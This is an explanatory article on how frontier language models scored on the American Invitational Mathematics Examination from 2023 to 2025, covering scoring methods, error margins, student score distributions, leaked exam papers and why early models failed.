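# Frontier language model scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 2023 to 2025

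## The exam and how a model's score on it is counted

The August 2024 version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o solved about 14% of the problems on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong American high school students. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, solved about 97% of the same problems, according to Vals AI's *AIME*, a public leaderboard.

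A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies to prompts. Developers used to test models' mathematical ability mainly on two problem sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (school contest problems). By September 2024 the leading models did so well on both that the scores no longer distinguished them, as OpenAI noted in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the model o1. The AIME was harder, and a program could grade it because every answer is a whole number. It also had new problems each year, and scores were available from the thousands of students who had attempted them.

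### The exam

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has run the AIME since 1983 as the middle stage of a longer competition. Students start with the AMC 10 or the AMC 12, each of which has 25 multiple-choice questions and lasts 75 minutes, according to MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*. The MAA then invites at least the top 2.5% of AMC 10 scorers and the top 5% of AMC 12 scorers to the AIME. The best qualifiers go on to the United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) or its junior version, where they write full proofs for six problems over two days. The MAA invited about 11% of the students who took the AIME in 2026, according to its *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026). It chose them by adding each student's AMC score to a multiple of their AIME score. That multiple was 10 for many years and 20 in the 2025–26 school year, so one AIME problem counted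 for more than three AMC problems that year.

The AIME has 15 problems and lasts three hours. Each answer is an integer from 000 to 999. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, so a student who uses the right method but makes an arithmetic error gets no credit. The instructions in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems* permit scratch paper, rulers and compasses and forbid calculators and computers. No problem requires calculus, according to MAA's *AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Competitions)*. Through 2026 the MAA set two versions a year, AIME I and an alternate called AIME II, and disqualified any student who took both.

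Many good problems have answers that are fractions or very large numbers, and the exam's writers convert these into three digits. In Problem 7 of the 2025 AIME I, the student writes a probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and submits m + n. The solution to Problem 15 of the same paper is a very large count, so the student submits the remainder after dividing it by 1,000.

The problems get harder from 1 to 15, though not perfectly evenly. The first few are at about the level of the AMC 12, according to Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*. In 2025, the third problem on the AIME I was about nine baseball players choosing among three flavours of ice cream, and a careful student could list the cases. The fifteenth was about triples of whole numbers, each between 1 and 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. There are about 387 million triples,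 so a student has to reason about the remainders that cubes leave when divided by powers of three. Both problems are worth one point, so raising a score from 13 to 14 is usually much harder than raising it from 3 to 4.

### One problem from start to finish

In Problem 1 of the 2025 AIME I, the student has to find every base b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97, and submit the sum of those bases. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7.

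So b + 7 must divide 9b + 7. The useful step is to rewrite the larger number:

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

Since b + 7 divides 9(b + 7), it divides the whole expression only when it divides 56. Because b is above 9, b + 7 is at least 17, and the only divisors of 56 that large are 28 and 56. These give b = 21 and b = 49, and the sum is 70, which the student enters as 070. As a check, in base 21 the two numbers are 28 and 196, and 196 is 7 times 28.

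The solutions in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* all use the divisors of 56. A student who followed the same steps but forgot that b must be greater than 9 would also include 1 and 7, submit 078, and score zero on the problem.

### How a model sits the exam

A tester sends the model one problem at a time, as text. Vals AI leaves out the few diagrams because the wording of those problems contains everything a solver needs. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that runs models on new contests soon after students have taken them, adds a short instruction. It tells the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer, an integer from 0 to 999, in a box using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. The model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, and then the boxed number. A program extracts that number and compares it with the official answer.

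The grading program ignores the working, so a model, like a student, can earn the point by spotting a pattern that happens to hold or by trying every case. The program can also make mistakes, which matter more on a short test. For this reason the *MathArena* researchers had a second language model check the grading, and read the reply themselves whenever the two disagreed. They also capped each reply at 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model that hits such a limit before boxing an answer normally loses the point. *AIME 2026* (2026), Inspect Evals' open-source version of the test, needed a fix to its grader in May 2026 because an empty reply from a model that had hit the limit crashed it.

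Most testers use all 30 problems from one year's AIME I and II, and Vals AI combines two years to get 60. Testers report the percentage solved, though some also convert it to the students' 15-point scale, on which 80% is 12 problems.

Guessing contributes almost nothing to these scores. There are 1,000 possible answers, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Someone who guessed on all 30 problems would have about a 3% chance of getting even one right. On the AMC, which has five choices per question, they would get five out of 25 right on average. Blind guessing therefore can't explain a score of two out of 15 on the AIME, though the model may have seen the problems before.

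### Which answer counts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same problem differently on different tries. Testers deal with this in several ways, and the choice of method can change a score by more than the gap between rival models.

The simplest measure, pass@1, is the average share of sampled answers that are correct. Under consensus, the tester collects many answers to each problem and submits the most common one; "cons@64" means a vote among 64 answers. Under re-ranking, the tester also collects many answers, but submits the one rated highest by a scoring function trained to judge solutions. With tool use, the model may write and run code while it works, and the tester can count its answers in any of these ways.

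Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 204, and a model without tools answers ten times: 408, 204, 408, 96, 204, 408, 612, 408, 204, 210. All four answers of 408 come from counting every case twice. Suppose also that the scoring function rates one of the solutions that reach 204 highest, and that the model gets nine out of ten new attempts right when it can run code.

| Way of counting | What the tester grades | Score on this problem |
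|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | All ten answers, separately | 30% |
| Consensus of ten | 408, the commonest answer | 0% |
| Re-ranking of ten | The top-rated answer, 204 | 100% |
| pass@1 with tools | Ten new answers, nine of them 204 | 90% |

Consensus does badly here because the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. Usually the wrong answers are more scattered. If two of the four 408s had been 111 and 350 instead, 204 would have won the vote and the consensus score would have been 100%, with pass@1 still at 30%.

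On real exams the vote tends to help. OpenAI reported three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME: 74% with a single sample per problem, 83% with a consensus of 64, and 93% after re-ranking 1,000 samples. That is a difference of almost three problems out of 15 with no change to the model. For GPT-4o the vote added only about four points, from 9.3% to 13.4%, since voting can't rescue a problem on which the model almost never finds the right answer. (The text of the same announcement gives GPT-4o 12%, which matches neither figure.)

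None of these measures gives credit just because at least one sample is correct. A measure that did would work poorly on this exam when many samples are drawn, because 1,000 blind guesses at a problem have a 63% chance of including the right answer.

Pass@1 without tools is the closest match to a student's single sitting, because a student hands in one answer per problem and can't take a vote among 64 separate attempts. Letting a model run code departs even further from the exam's rules, and it removes most of the difficulty from some problems. An ordinary computer needs only seconds to check all 387 million triples in the 2025 problem about cubes, and doing so requires no insight into why the count is what it is.

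Even pass@1 is only roughly comparable to a student's score. The model has a length limit instead of a three-hour time limit, and testers often average several complete runs. As Wang observes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this can't be done with a student, because people can't forget their earlier attempts. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of the score from one sitting without raising the expected score.

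### How much a score on 30 problems can tell

With 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. Chance alone can easily move a model by one or two problems between runs, according to *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). The usual measure of such uncertainty is the standard error. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

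SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

where p is the share of problems solved and N is the number of problems. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score gives a 95% confidence interval. For a model that solves 27 of 30 problems, p is 0.9, p(1 − p) is 0.09, and dividing by 30 gives 0.003. The square root is about 0.055, so the interval is 90% plus or minus roughly 11 points. The margin is wider in the middle of the scale, about 18 points at a score of 50%.

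This calculation treats the 30 problems as a random sample from a much larger pool of problems that the exam's writers could have set, so the interval estimates how the model would score on that whole pool. The margin of error for these 30 problems alone would be smaller.

The formula is also unreliable near the top of the scale. For the model with 27 correct answers (90%), the upper end of the interval is about 101%, and for a model that solves all 30 problems the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that intervals of this type, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), are too narrow on small tests. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For the model at 90%, the Wilson interval runs from about 74% to 97%. It extends further below the score than above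 it, which matters for interpreting the scores above 90% that companies began to announce in 2024.

Repeated runs remove only part of the uncertainty. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts. One comes from the model's varying answers to the same problem, and running the exam K times divides this part by K. The other comes from which problems happened to be on the exam, and only more problems will reduce it.

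Miller considers a model whose chances of solving the problems are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. In a single run, two thirds of the variance in its score comes from randomness in the model's answers and one third from the choice of problems. On a 30-problem exam, the standard error would be 9.1 percentage points with one run, 6.5 with four, and 5.3 even with unlimited runs.

Readers of published margins can easily overlook the second piece. *MathArena* lists OpenAI's o4-mini at 91.7% on the 2025 AIME, plus or minus 4.9 points, after four runs. That margin fits the formula with N = 120, which treats four answers to each of 30 problems as answers to 120 separate problems. Miller warns against this because repeated answers to one problem aren't independent evidence about the wider pool of problems. With N = 30, the same score has a margin of 9.9 points. The proper margin lies between the two,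 depending on how often o4-mini changed its answers between runs. Inspect Evals avoids this issue in its 2026 exam results, which list GPT-5 nano at 76.7% with a standard error of 7.9 points, about what 30 problems should give.

A comparison between two models that took the same exam can be more precise than either score suggests. A hard set of problems lowers both scores, and comparing the models problem by problem cancels much of that shared effect. Wang found, across many tests and pairs of models, that randomness in the answers usually added more variation to these comparisons than the choice of problems did, so averaging over repeated runs makes them much more precise. The shared effect doesn't cancel when one score is from the 2024 exam and the other is from the 2025 exam, because the 2025 problems may have been easier.

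## What students who qualify for the exam score

Students took the same AIME exams as the models, so their scores help show how hard each year's exam was and how good a given score is. The median student solved four of the 15 problems in 2023 and six in 2025. In 2010, a year for which complete counts survive, one student in ten solved ten or more, and five of the 6,528 students solved all 15.

### Who takes the exam

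The MAA admits more students to the AIME than the minimum shares it guarantees. Since 2023 it has invited roughly the top 6–8% on the AMC 10 and the top 13–15% on the AMC 12. For the 2026 exam, a student needed 96 points out of 150 on one version of the AMC 12 to qualify, and 127.5 to be in the top 5%, according to *2025–26 AIME Qualifying Thresholds Released*, a notice from Random Math, a mathematics school in California. A few more students qualify through the USA Mathematical Talent Search, a separate proof-writing contest.

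The MAA invited about 600 students to its 2026 olympiads, or about 11% of those who took the AIME, which implies that around 5,500 students took it. That season, 31,608 students took the first of two AMC 10 papers and 20,438 took the first AMC 12, according to *Solutions for Sale*, an investigation by Tatler, the student newspaper of Lakeside School in Seattle. The MAA's totals cover only students in the United States and Canada because it keeps overseas results out of its system, according to its *AMC Policies*.

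About two thirds of the 2010 participants were in their last two years of high school, according to MAA's *2010 AIME I*, which gives score counts by grade for both versions of that year's exam. Another 345 were in eighth grade or below, and 31 of them (9%) scored 10 or more, compared with 10% of all participants.

Preparation varies a lot. One California student who had taken the AIME described studying for 15 to 20 hours a week at the height of the season, according to *Allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads* (2026) in El Estoque, another student newspaper. A Lakeside student who narrowly missed qualifying for the 2026 exam had spent three or four hours a week, Tatler reported in *Losing Meaning*, the follow-up to its first investigation. The AIME median therefore reflects students who have already beaten most entrants in a contest for keen students,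 though many of them are not specialists. It is a poor guide to how high school students in general would score.

### Averages from 2023 to 2026

The mean score on the AIME I was 4.28 in 2023, 5.89 in 2024, 6.16 in 2025 and 6.26 in 2026. On the AIME II it was 4.40, 5.45, 6.24 and 6.55. The median was the same on both versions each year: 4 in 2023, 5 in 2024, and 6 in both 2025 and 2026. A model therefore had to solve 27% of the problems to match the median student in 2023, and 40% in 2025.

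The rise since 2023 looks less dramatic over a longer period because 2023 was an unusually low starting point. From 2014 on, the 2023 AIME I had the lowest mean of either version, at 4.28, and the 2015 AIME II had the highest, at 6.63. Still, the AIME I means for 2025 and 2026 are the two highest for that version since at least 2014.

Mean scores on the two versions of the exam can differ by this much within a single year. In 2010 the mean was 4.12 on the AIME I and 5.91 on the AIME II, and the medians were 3 and 6. Part of that gap may come from differences between the students who took each version, since nobody took both. Comparisons between years have the same problem. The mean on the AIME I rose by 1.9 problems between 2023 and 2025, or 12.5 percentage points. If the students were equally good in both years, a model's score could have risen by roughly that much just because the 2025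 exam was easier. If the 2025 students were stronger, or more of them had seen the answers beforehand, the difference in difficulty was smaller than the rise in the mean.

### From a score to a percentile

Means and medians don't show how rare a score of 12 or 13 is. The MAA used to post detailed statistics for past contests on its website, but the server was down by April 2025, according to the forum post *Did anyone archive the AMC statistics from the old MAA website* (Kevedu, 2025). Full counts for 2010 are still available in the MAA's *2010 Composite AIME / AMC Matrix for All Participants*, which covers both versions of that year's exam. The percentile in the last column of the table below is the share of students who scored lower plus half the share who got the same score.

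| AIME score | Students in 2010 | Share with this score or higher | Approximate percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 394 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 615 | 94.0% | 10.7 |
| 2 | 699 | 84.5% | 20.8 |
| 3 | 806 | 73.8% | 32.3 |
| 4 | 763 | 61.5% | 44.4 |
| 5 | 682 | 49.8% | 55.4 |
| 6 | 610 | 39.4% | 65.3 |
| 7 | 520 | 30.0% | 74.0 |
| 8 | 430 | 22.0% | 81.3 |
| 9 | 359 | 15.5% | 87.3 |
| 10 | 245 | 10.0% | 91.9 |
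| 11 | 197 | 6.2% | 95.3 |
| 12 | 109 | 3.2% | 97.6 |
| 13 | 72 | 1.5% | 99.0 |
| 14 | 22 | 0.4% | 99.8 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.1% | 99.96 |

The mean score in this group was 4.92. While 1,009 students (15%) solved one problem or none, 650 scored 10 or more, 208 scored 12 or more, and only 27 scored 14 or 15.

Students get whole-number scores, but a model's average over several runs can fall between them, at 11.1 for example. The fairer way to place that average among students is to interpolate in the last column. In 2010, a score of 11 was at percentile 95.3 and a score of 12 was at 97.6, so 11.1 comes out at about 95.5. Counting the students who scored below 11.1 gives 96.8%, since 208 students, or 3.2%, scored 12 or more. That count is a little generous to the model because it puts the model ahead of all 197 students who scored 11, for a difference of a tenth of a problem.

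An average is also less affected by luck than a student's single score. A student who would average 11.1 over many similar exams could easily score 9 on one day and 13 on another, which were the 87th and 99th percentiles in 2010. Some of the 208 students who scored 12 or more would have averaged less than 11.1 over more exams.

The percentile also depends on the year, since the 2025 means were about 1.3 problems higher than the 2010 mean. A crude correction is to subtract 1.3 from the model's score before using the table, which lowers the score from 11.1 to 9.8, at about the 91st percentile.

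This probably overcorrects, because scores at the very top seem to move less than scores in the middle. Pengi AI's *Math Competition Performance 2022-2023 Roundup* (2022), a tutoring company's page dated before the exam it covers, gives the 2023 cutoffs as 6 for the top quarter, 11 for the top 2.5% and 13 for the top 1%. In 2010, when the exam was easier, the first two cutoffs were one point higher, at 7 and 12, and the third was also 13. A reasonable range for an average of 11.1 on the 2025 exam is therefore the 91st to the 96th percentile.

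### The top 1% in 2025

*MathArena* compares models with "the top 1%" of human participants and gives that group's score on the 2025 AIME as 84.4%, or about 12.7 problems out of 15. It doesn't specify whether this is the group's lowest score or its average. In 2010, when the top 1% was 65 students, their lowest score was 13 (87%) and their average was 13.5 (90%).

The figure falls between 12 correct answers (80%) and 13 (86.7%), so it can't be the lowest qualifying score on a single paper. It could only be an average if some students in the top 1% scored 12 or less. The entry score for the top 1% would then be lower than the 13 of 2010 and 2023, even though the typical student did better in 2025 than in either of those years.

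The researchers most likely got 84.4% by combining entry scores from the two versions of the exam, or by interpolating between whole scores. For example, if the entry score was 12 on one version and 13 on the other, and twice as many students took the second, the weighted average would be 12.67, or 84.4%. The researchers also compared the 2024 and 2025 exams using quantiles of human scores, which are thresholds, so it makes sense to treat 84.4% as an approximate entry score for the top 1%. A model that reaches it has done about as well as the lowest-scoring student in that group, and less well than the average one.

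### What it takes to reach the olympiad

Another common human benchmark is qualification for the USAMO. Instead of a pass mark on the AIME, the MAA sets a cutoff for the combined AMC and AIME total, called the index. In 2025 the AIME score still counted ten times, according to MAA's *2025 USAMO and USAJMO Thresholds Now Available* (2025). The USAMO index used the AMC 12 score, and the junior olympiad's used the AMC 10 score. The AIME score a student needed was therefore

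(cutoff − AMC score) / 10, rounded up to a whole number.

*USAMO and USAJMO Qualification Cutoffs*, a list from the mathematics education organisation Areteem, gives a separate cutoff for each combination of AMC and AIME papers. In 2025, the cutoff for the AMC 12A and AIME I was 237 points. A student with 120 points on the AMC needed another 117 from the AIME, where each problem is worth 10 points, so the student had to solve 12 problems. With the same AMC score but other versions of the two papers, a student had to solve 13 or 14.

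Participants in the 2010 AIME averaged 103 points on the AMC. A student with a similar AMC 12A score, 103.5, would have needed 14 on the 2025 AIME I to qualify for the USAMO. Only 27 students reached 14 on either version of the AIME in 2010. A student with a perfect AMC score of 150 would have needed 9. With an AMC 12A score of 120, the AIME I score needed was 11 in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 12 in 2025.

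The AMC and AIME test overlapping skills, but a student can do very well on one and badly on the other. In the MAA counts for 2010, the 868 students with the lowest listed AMC score, 88.5, averaged 2.9 on the AIME. The 104 students who scored 132 on the AMC averaged 7.7. The nine students with perfect AMC scores had AIME scores ranging from 2 to 13.

A model tested only on the AIME has no index. Whether its score would be high enough for the olympiad depends on the AMC score combined with it. In 2024, for example, a student who scored 14 on the AIME needed between 80 and 108 points on the AMC 12, depending on which versions of the two exams the student took.

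### "Top 500 students"

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said that the model's score of 13.9 out of 15 with re-ranking placed it among the top 500 students nationally. By the 2010 counts, this is true but greatly understates the model's rank. Only 27 students scored 14 or more that year, so 13.9 would have ranked 28th. A score of 10 was enough for the top 500, since 405 students scored 11 or more and another 245 scored 10.

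Scores were higher in 2024, but not nearly high enough to change this. Probably between 5,500 and 6,500 students took the exam, so 13.9 would have ranked as low as 500th only if about 8 or 9% of them had scored 14 or 15. In 2010, 0.4% did. The top-1% cutoffs for 2023 and 2025 suggest that the share scoring 14 or 15 was below 1% in those years too, which would be at most about 65 students.

The phrase is a much better fit for o1's single-sample average of 74%, or 11.1 of 15 problems. With a correction for the higher mean in 2024, roughly 400 students would have scored higher. OpenAI may have taken the number from the olympiads, for which the MAA selected about 500 students a year in total.

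### Leaked papers and the 2027 exam

All of these comparisons assume that the students solved the problems themselves. There is good evidence that some recent participants did not, though most of it concerns the AMC. *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning* (Javeri, 2026) reported that sellers openly offered copies of the AMC 12 on social media in autumn 2025, before students had taken it. Tatler obtained a file with the real AMC 12A problems and solutions, and verified that a seller had posted it a full day before the exam. One AMC paper usually sold for $200 to $400.

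The AMC scores from that season are hard to explain without cheating. More than 250 students got a perfect score on the AMC 12A, according to Tatler, and the most in any earlier year was 46. About 20,400 students took part, so perfect scores more than filled the top 1% (about 204 students), and the MAA set the cutoff for its top-1% award at 150 out of 150. An easier exam could produce more perfect scores, but it should also raise the scores of ordinary participants.

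An anonymous student who campaigns for better security applied the same reasoning to earlier AMC papers, telling El Estoque that the mean, the median and the middle of the distribution had changed little between 2018 and 2023, while very high scores had become much more common. The student called this suspicious but not definitive.

Cheating on the AMC affects who qualifies for the AIME. The score needed to qualify from the AMC 12 rose by nearly 20 points in autumn 2025, and some honest students lost their places to people who had bought answers. Students who cheat on the AMC and then take the AIME without help probably score badly, which lowers the AIME average.

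Leaks of the AIME itself push scores up, and at least one is well documented. Tatler verified that someone posted the 2026 AIME II online at 5:46 a.m. Pacific time, about five hours before the exam began. An MAA spokeswoman told the newspaper that competition managers had received the AIME only 30 minutes before the start. She also confirmed that the MAA had found violations and disqualified students, some for life, but did not give numbers.

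Leaked answers could distort the top of the distribution most. With 5,500 participants, the top 1% is only 55 students, so 60 people with a stolen answer key could fill it while barely moving the median. This doesn't seem to have happened in 2025. If more than 1% of participants had copied a full set of answers, the entry score for the top 1% would have been 14 or 15, but the *MathArena* figure is below 13. Cheaters who deliberately got a few problems wrong could still be in the data. The MAA limits the distortion by removing the scores of students it catches cheating from its historical records.

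This check isn't possible for 2026, because the MAA didn't publish the olympiad cutoffs and no comparable top-1% figure exists. Undetected cheating among top scorers inflates the human scores used for comparison, so a model's percentile among honest students would be somewhat higher than its percentile in the official results.

In August 2026 the MAA announced changes to the AIME for 2027, citing the integrity of the competition. Students will take the exam at Pearson testing centres within a two-day window, and there will be no AIME II. They must be at least 13 years old and pay an $85 fee, though the MAA offers financial aid. The exam will have two 90-minute halves, with eight problems in the first and seven in the second, so students will no longer be able to finish the easy problems quickly and spend two hours on the last few. Once a student has qualified for the AIME, their AMC score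 will no longer count towards the olympiads. Scores from 2027 onwards will therefore reflect a different format and a somewhat different group of students. The minimum age alone would have excluded some of the 88 participants in 2010 who were in seventh grade or below.

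## March 2023 to August 2024: one or two problems out of fifteen

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with scores on dozens of academic and professional exams, but the AIME was not among them. The only mathematics contests in its technical report were the AMC 12, where GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150, and the AMC 10, where it scored 30, the average a student would get by guessing at random on all 25 questions. Neither score was close to qualifying for the AIME.

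### The scores

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in June 2024, contains one of the earliest comparisons of models on the AIME itself. The paper introduced a model for programming and mathematics and compared it with five commercial models on the 2024 exam, which students had taken about four months earlier. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token and so gives a single, nearly fixed answer. They allowed no tools or voting.

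The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest of the five models, solved one problem out of 30. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved two each, and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo solved three. The original GPT-4 wasn't in the comparison, but it probably would have done no better than its successors.

With one answer per problem, these differences are too small to rank the models. The 95% Wilson interval for two correct answers out of 30 is about 2% to 21%, which includes every other score in the comparison.

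OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 has better figures for GPT-4o, because OpenAI sampled many answers to each problem. GPT-4o's pass@1 score was 9.3%, or 1.4 problems out of 15. The announcement's text gives 12%, or 1.8 problems, and a vote among 64 answers scored 13.4%, or 2.0 problems.

Other testers evaluated these models later. *AceMath*, a December 2024 paper on a family of mathematics models, included a greedy run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 2024 exam. After the 2025 exam, *MathArena* averaged four runs on the new problems, and Vals AI averaged eight runs on each of the 2024 and 2025 exams.

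| Model | Tester | When tested | Exam | Score | Problems out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* | June 2024 | 2024 | 3.3% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* | June 2024 | 2024 | 10.0% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* | June 2024 | 2024 | 6.7% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* | June 2024 | 2024 | 6.7% | 1.0 |
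| GPT-4o (May 2024) | *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* | June 2024 | 2024 | 6.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | September 2024 | 2024 | 9.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Vals AI | 2025 or later | 2024 and 2025 | 14.0% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Vals AI | 2025 or later | 2024 and 2025 | 11.9% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | *MathArena* | 2025 | 2025 | 11.7% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | *AceMath* | December 2024 | 2024 | 13.3% | 2.0 |
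| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Vals AI | 2025 or later | 2024 and 2025 | 10.0% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *MathArena* | 2025 | 2025 | 3.3% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 002) | Vals AI | 2025 or later | 2024 and 2025 | 18.8% | 2.8 |

An update of Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest score in the table, but Google released it in late September 2024, just after this period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results vary the most, from half a problem on the 2025 exam to two on the 2024 exam. Some of that variation is chance, but the model's training data may also have included some of the 2024 problems, which were public months before the October version came out.

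GPT-4o's score of 1.4 to 1.8 problems would have put it near the bottom of the students who took the exam. That range corresponds to roughly the 15th to 19th percentile by the 2010 score counts, or about the 8th to 11th after correcting for the higher mean in 2024. The median student that year solved five.

### Why the models failed

These models did well on easier mathematics. In DeepSeek's comparison, GPT-4o solved 95.8% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 76.6% of the contest problems in MATH, but 6.7% of the AIME problems. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of steps a solver has to get right in a row.

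Problem 9 of the 2025 AIME I is a good illustration. The parabola y = x² − 4 turns 60° counterclockwise around the origin, and the student has to find where the original and the rotated curve meet in the fourth quadrant. Language models usually solve it by direct calculation, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a study of a 2025 model. They apply the rotation formula to get an equation for the new curve, substitute y = x² − 4 into it, and arrive at

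3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

They then have to solve this equation, and a sign error anywhere in the expansion makes the answer wrong. A student who notices that the rotation has the same effect as a reflection in the line y = −√3x only needs to solve a quadratic equation to find where that line meets the original parabola. By 2025 the leading models could do the long calculation reliably. Epoch AI attributes the later gains on contests like the AIME to this kind of improvement rather than to cleverer solutions.

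Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly small errors add up. Suppose a solution has 30 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. With 99% reliability per step it would be 74%. A modest gain in the reliability of single steps can therefore produce a large gain on the exam.

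The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step of every problem. In practice, some problems suit a model much better than others. Suppose the model is 99% reliable per step on half the problems and 91% reliable on the other half, so that the average is still 95%. It would solve 74% of the easier problems and 6% of the harder ones, or 40% overall, almost twice the original estimate. The example shows why uneven reliability raises the expected score, but it isn't a basis for predicting actual scores.

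The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it corrected half its errors, the error rate per step would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of a correct answer over 30 steps would rise from 21% to 47%.

The models of this period wrote short solutions, which left little room for such repairs. In Vals AI's runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used an average of 705 tokens per problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro 936, and GPT-4o about 1,300, or roughly two pages of working. Two pages is enough for a complete solution to most AIME problems, but not for several failed attempts and a check of the result as well. OpenAI's o1 used an average of 11,080 tokens per problem.

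Short working can't fully explain the low scores, though. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, also averaged about 1,310 tokens per problem when Vals AI ran it without its extended reasoning mode, and it solved 77%. Both exams had been public for months by then, so some of that score may come from memorization. Even so, the result suggests that the earlier models made too many errors in the working they did write, as well as writing too little.

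*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a solution by Qwen2-Math-72B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to an olympiad-level problem about sums of digits. Near the start, the solution contains the false claim that a number and the sum of its digits are always both even or both odd. The number 12 is even, but its digits add up to 3, which is odd. The model did not test the claim on any examples, and the rest of the solution depends on it.

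One solution isn't enough to tell how often this happened. OpenAI's account of o1 suggests the weakness was common, because the company says training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. But this is a developer's description of its new product, and OpenAI didn't publish a count of GPT-4o's errors.

It is also uncertain whether the models failed mainly on the later problems. According to Epoch AI, in mid-2024 they could solve only the easiest problems on the AIME and similar contests. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on 48 problems from the 2024 and 2025 exams, letting it write code and combining several attempts into one answer. It solved seven problems, three more than without this help, and the seven were scattered throughout the exams. Seven is a small sample, and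 the use of code may have changed which problems were hard.

### What developers tried

Before September 2024, developers could raise these scores mainly by training a larger model, training a model on more mathematics, or sampling many answers and choosing among them. Some also let the model run code. Yang and colleagues report results for all of these methods on the 2024 exam. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 30, with greedy decoding unless it lists a vote or re-ranking.

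| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Qwen2-Math, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion | 1 | 6 |
| Specialised mathematics training | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 7 |
| Consensus of 64 answers | Qwen2-Math-72B | 6 | 8 |
| Re-ranking of 256 answers | Qwen2-Math-72B | 6 | 11 |
| Re-ranking of 256 answers | Gemini 1.5 Pro, specialised in mathematics | 7 | 8 |
| Running code | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 9 | 12 |

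Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and a model with more of them costs more to train and run. In the Qwen2-Math family, a model with 48 times as many parameters as another solved five more problems. Larger general models also did better. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters solved one problem in DeepSeek's comparison, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion solved five in *AceMath*. The two Llama models were also different versions, so size may not account for the whole difference.

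Specialised training helped Gemini at least as much, and the model's name suggests it was no larger. Alibaba took the same approach with Qwen2-Math, which it said in August 2024 was better at mathematics than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to TechNode's *Alibaba says its math specific AI model outperforms rivals* (2024). Alibaba trained a general model further on about 700 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, books, code, exam questions and computer-generated problems, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions that reached the right answer.

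This kind of training didn't always work. NuminaMath-72B, another specialised model of similar size, solved only one problem out of 30. Gains on one exam also may not have carried over fully to the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reran Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it averaged 15.7% on the 2024 exam and 10.7% on the 2025 exam, although students did slightly better in 2025. The model's scores varied by about four points from run to run on each exam, so the drop is weak evidence at best.

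### Why voting helped so little

Voting can't rescue a problem that a model almost never solves, and for these models most AIME problems were probably like that. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of solving two of the 30 problems, a 40% chance on another two, and a 1% chance on each of the other 26. Its pass@1 is

(2 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.40 + 26 × 0.01) / 30 ≈ 9.2%

If the wrong answers are scattered, a vote over many sampled answers gets the first four problems right almost every time, for a score of 13.3%. The scores from these invented chances are close to GPT-4o's actual 9.3% and 13.4%. Sampling 64,000 answers instead of 64 would not raise the score, because on the remaining 26 problems some wrong answer would nearly always be more common than the right one.

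Other models gained about as little. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 went from four problems to five with a vote among 64 answers, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B stayed at nine. *SBSC* (2025), a paper on solving contest problems with code, gives a steadier estimate because it tested DeepSeekCoder 2.5 on 11 years of AIME exams, about 330 problems. The model's score rose from 8.5% with one answer to 10.3% with a vote among seven, or about six more problems.

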